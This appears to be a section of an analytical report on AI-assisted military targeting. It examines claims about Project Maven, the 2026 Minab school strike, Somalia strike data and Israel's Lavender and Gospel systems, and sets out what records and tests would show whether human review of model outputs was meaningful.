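*Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, CSET, 2024) reports the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

If that is right, each person handles a hundred times as much material. The claim is about gathering and sorting information, not how often either group was wrong. The corps was also comparing its exercises with a real war two decades earlier, and ordinary software such as shared maps and databases could account for some of the difference. A fairer test would give both kinds of team the same exercise problems with known answers, then record their hours and errors.

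The figures from the 2026 war with Iran also measure speed. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). In that account, Maven's algorithms identified potential targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude helped planners sort information and set priorities. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month.

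The first day's figure works out to one target every 86 seconds, and the later average to roughly 400 a day. These rates don't show how long anyone considered each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners could have prepared much of the first day's list long before the war. To learn how carefully anyone decided, a reviewer would need to know how long people spent on each target and how old the information behind it was.

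Even perfect records of that kind would leave open the larger question of whether leaders had defined the problem correctly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Feldstein was also one of five witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The others came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

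The warning is plausible, given how reviewers behave in experiments when they have little time or evidence, but it only describes what may happen. Congress could test it by asking how long actual reviews took, what share of outputs reviewers rejected, and what information they had at the time.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. It reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 deaths, and in July a UN communication gave at least 168.

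Turse reported that an early Pentagon inquiry blamed the incident on a US "targeting error". The military had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although the head of US Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026)).

Most public information about AI's part comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

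The site of the Minab school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the compound, and that the school had a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody recorded them in the main database used for targeting. The failure therefore began while people were gathering information, before Maven recommended anything, and a later review that relied on the same database had little chance of catching it.

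An AI-enabled system probably played a part, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed this. It is less clear whether a learned model made an error. Maven may have used such a model to rank the site, or just passed on the database's label, as a rule-based program would. The distinction affects the remedy, because retraining a model would not correct an outdated label.

It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. People can make this kind of mistake without machine learning. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials located the wrong building and consulted databases that lacked the embassy's current address. Maven may have reduced the time available for someone to notice a mistake, since Bloomberg's sources said that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

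David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person can approve a list that contains a wrong label. The useful records would be the database entry with the date it was last checked, Maven's output as it was displayed, the analysts' notes about the school, a record of where those notes were sent, and how long each approver took.

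The Pentagon probably holds much of this information. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members, but CNN later reported that a separate intelligence review had been delayed (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

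### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early years. It begins with a 2019 raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, during which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost an arm and two of his friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

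The software appears to have correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is instead about what evidence the commander had on whether the people inside were a threat. The label as displayed, the video and the commander's stated reasons would help greatly to settle it.

Shabibi then discusses Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures for the two years on either side of that date. The rates per strike below are derived from those figures.

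| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 therefore correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the higher rate of deaths per strike.

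The second part is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate of harm had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap this wide about a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims can also change the average substantially.

Policy changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The looser rules covered all of the second period but only part of the first.

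These changes could explain the whole increase. In the terms used for the convoy, people had lowered the probability they required before acting, which would produce more strikes and more mistakes whatever the source of their information. But the faster strikes aren't fully separate from Maven, because its aims included finding more targets and speeding up the process. Adjusting for the number of strikes might therefore remove part of Maven's own effect.

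Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair answer to people who claim it made strikes more accurate, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Analysts could check both views by comparing strikes with and without AI in the same months under the same rules. They would need a list of strikes that recorded whether an AI output contributed, what it was, and which rules applied.

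The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. In one exception, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq in 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Even in this case, the public doesn't know what the software displayed or whether it contributed to his death.

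Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which the investigation draws on, puts the early models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on drone footage from that country. Repeating the comparison for recent years will be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that Africa Command acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 up to early December but stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments last year.

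### Lavender and Gospel

The most specific public claims about human review concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender rates people as possible members of armed groups, and Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on how the army had used Lavender early in the war, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly checking that the person was male. They also said that the army had approved this use after a check of several hundred cases found that about 10 per cent of the marks were wrong.

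The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. In Washington Post reporting from December 2024, the military said its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders. The Post also described disagreement among senior officers about whether the machines' recommendations got enough scrutiny, so its reporting does not fully support either side.

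The accounts may conflict partly because the military was describing what its rules require, while Abraham's sources were describing what they say they did. Both could be true if officers under pressure ignored the rules. The 20-second figure also comes from a few people's recollections of one stage of the process, and other units may have worked differently. Logs of when each reviewer opened and closed a case, which evidence they looked at and how many cases they rejected would settle most of these questions. They would show how reviews were done, whatever the military calls the software.

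The 10 per cent figure concerns the earlier check of the model, and it is hard to interpret. If the sample had 300 cases and 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent. Across 37,000 people, a 10 per cent rate would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. But the rate depends on how the checkers defined an error and whether they had better information than Lavender used. If they used the same phone records, they would have repeated some of its mistakes without noticing. An auditor would need the sample, the definition of an error and the evidence behind each verdict.

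None of these figures applies to Gospel. Mislabeling a building is a different error from mislabeling a person, and someone would have to measure it separately. The Georgia Tech article classifies both as decision support systems because people ultimately make the decisions, but that classification doesn't show how much work the people did.

### Changing the model's use afterwards

US Army units hold an *after-action review* following training or operations. The participants discuss what they intended, what happened, why, and what to do differently next time. There is reasonable evidence that such discussions help. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) and found that debriefs improved performance by about 20 to 25 per cent on average. Reviews of this kind work best when people can see the results of their decisions, but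 they often cannot see what would have happened if they had chosen another option.

For a model, the review also has to identify the right thing to change.

| Finding | What should change | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Only 6 per cent of segments with a score of 0.3 are mined | The probability on the screen | The threshold |
| A strike also blocks the road for two days, so the loss is 200 and not 100 | The threshold, from 10 to 5 per cent | The model |
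| Reviewers had the engineers' notes but didn't open them | Training with past cases, and perhaps the time allowed | The model and the threshold |
| Most of the missed mines were in wet soil | Permitted uses: no wet roads until a new test | Use on dry gravel |

The first two are easy to confuse. After a run of false alarms, a staff may raise the threshold even though the losses haven't changed and only the scores are wrong. If somebody later fixes the scores, the threshold will be too high, and the staff will send trucks over segments they should avoid.

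A single mine strike is also weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. Suppose the convoys drive over 500 unflagged segments in the first district. Even if the model works exactly as tested, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one of those segments is mined. Four or more mined segments would be a much stronger sign of trouble, since the chance of that is only about 2 per cent if the model works as tested. The commander should not wait for four strikes before acting. Suspending a model for a week needs much less evidence than abandoning it, so the commander can suspend it after the first strike, have engineers inspect more unflagged road, and decide whether to withdraw it permanently once their results are in.

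After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for updating old entries. These changes address the reported fault, but Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases itself, and some officials and outside experts still worry about outdated intelligence.

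A convoy headquarters could test a similar fix by replaying one of its own failures. Suppose its trucks once set off for a bridge that had closed a month earlier. In an exercise, the staff could mix the outdated bridge report with 50 sound ones and give them all to officers who don't know the case. The staff would then count how often the software or the officers catch the outdated report, and how many sound reports they wrongly question. The exercise should also check whether the correction reaches the database, since at Minab some analysts reportedly knew about the school and the database was never updated.

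There are simpler signs that a review has had no effect. The threshold, the training cases and the list of permitted roads may all date from before the accident. The same finding may appear in the next review, or reviewers may still approve outputs as quickly as before.

A finding that everyone followed procedure deserves particular suspicion. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. If that is correct, either the procedures were faulty or someone had accepted the risk of such deaths. An inquiry that only checks compliance leaves the next crew with the same procedures and doesn't identify who accepted the risk.
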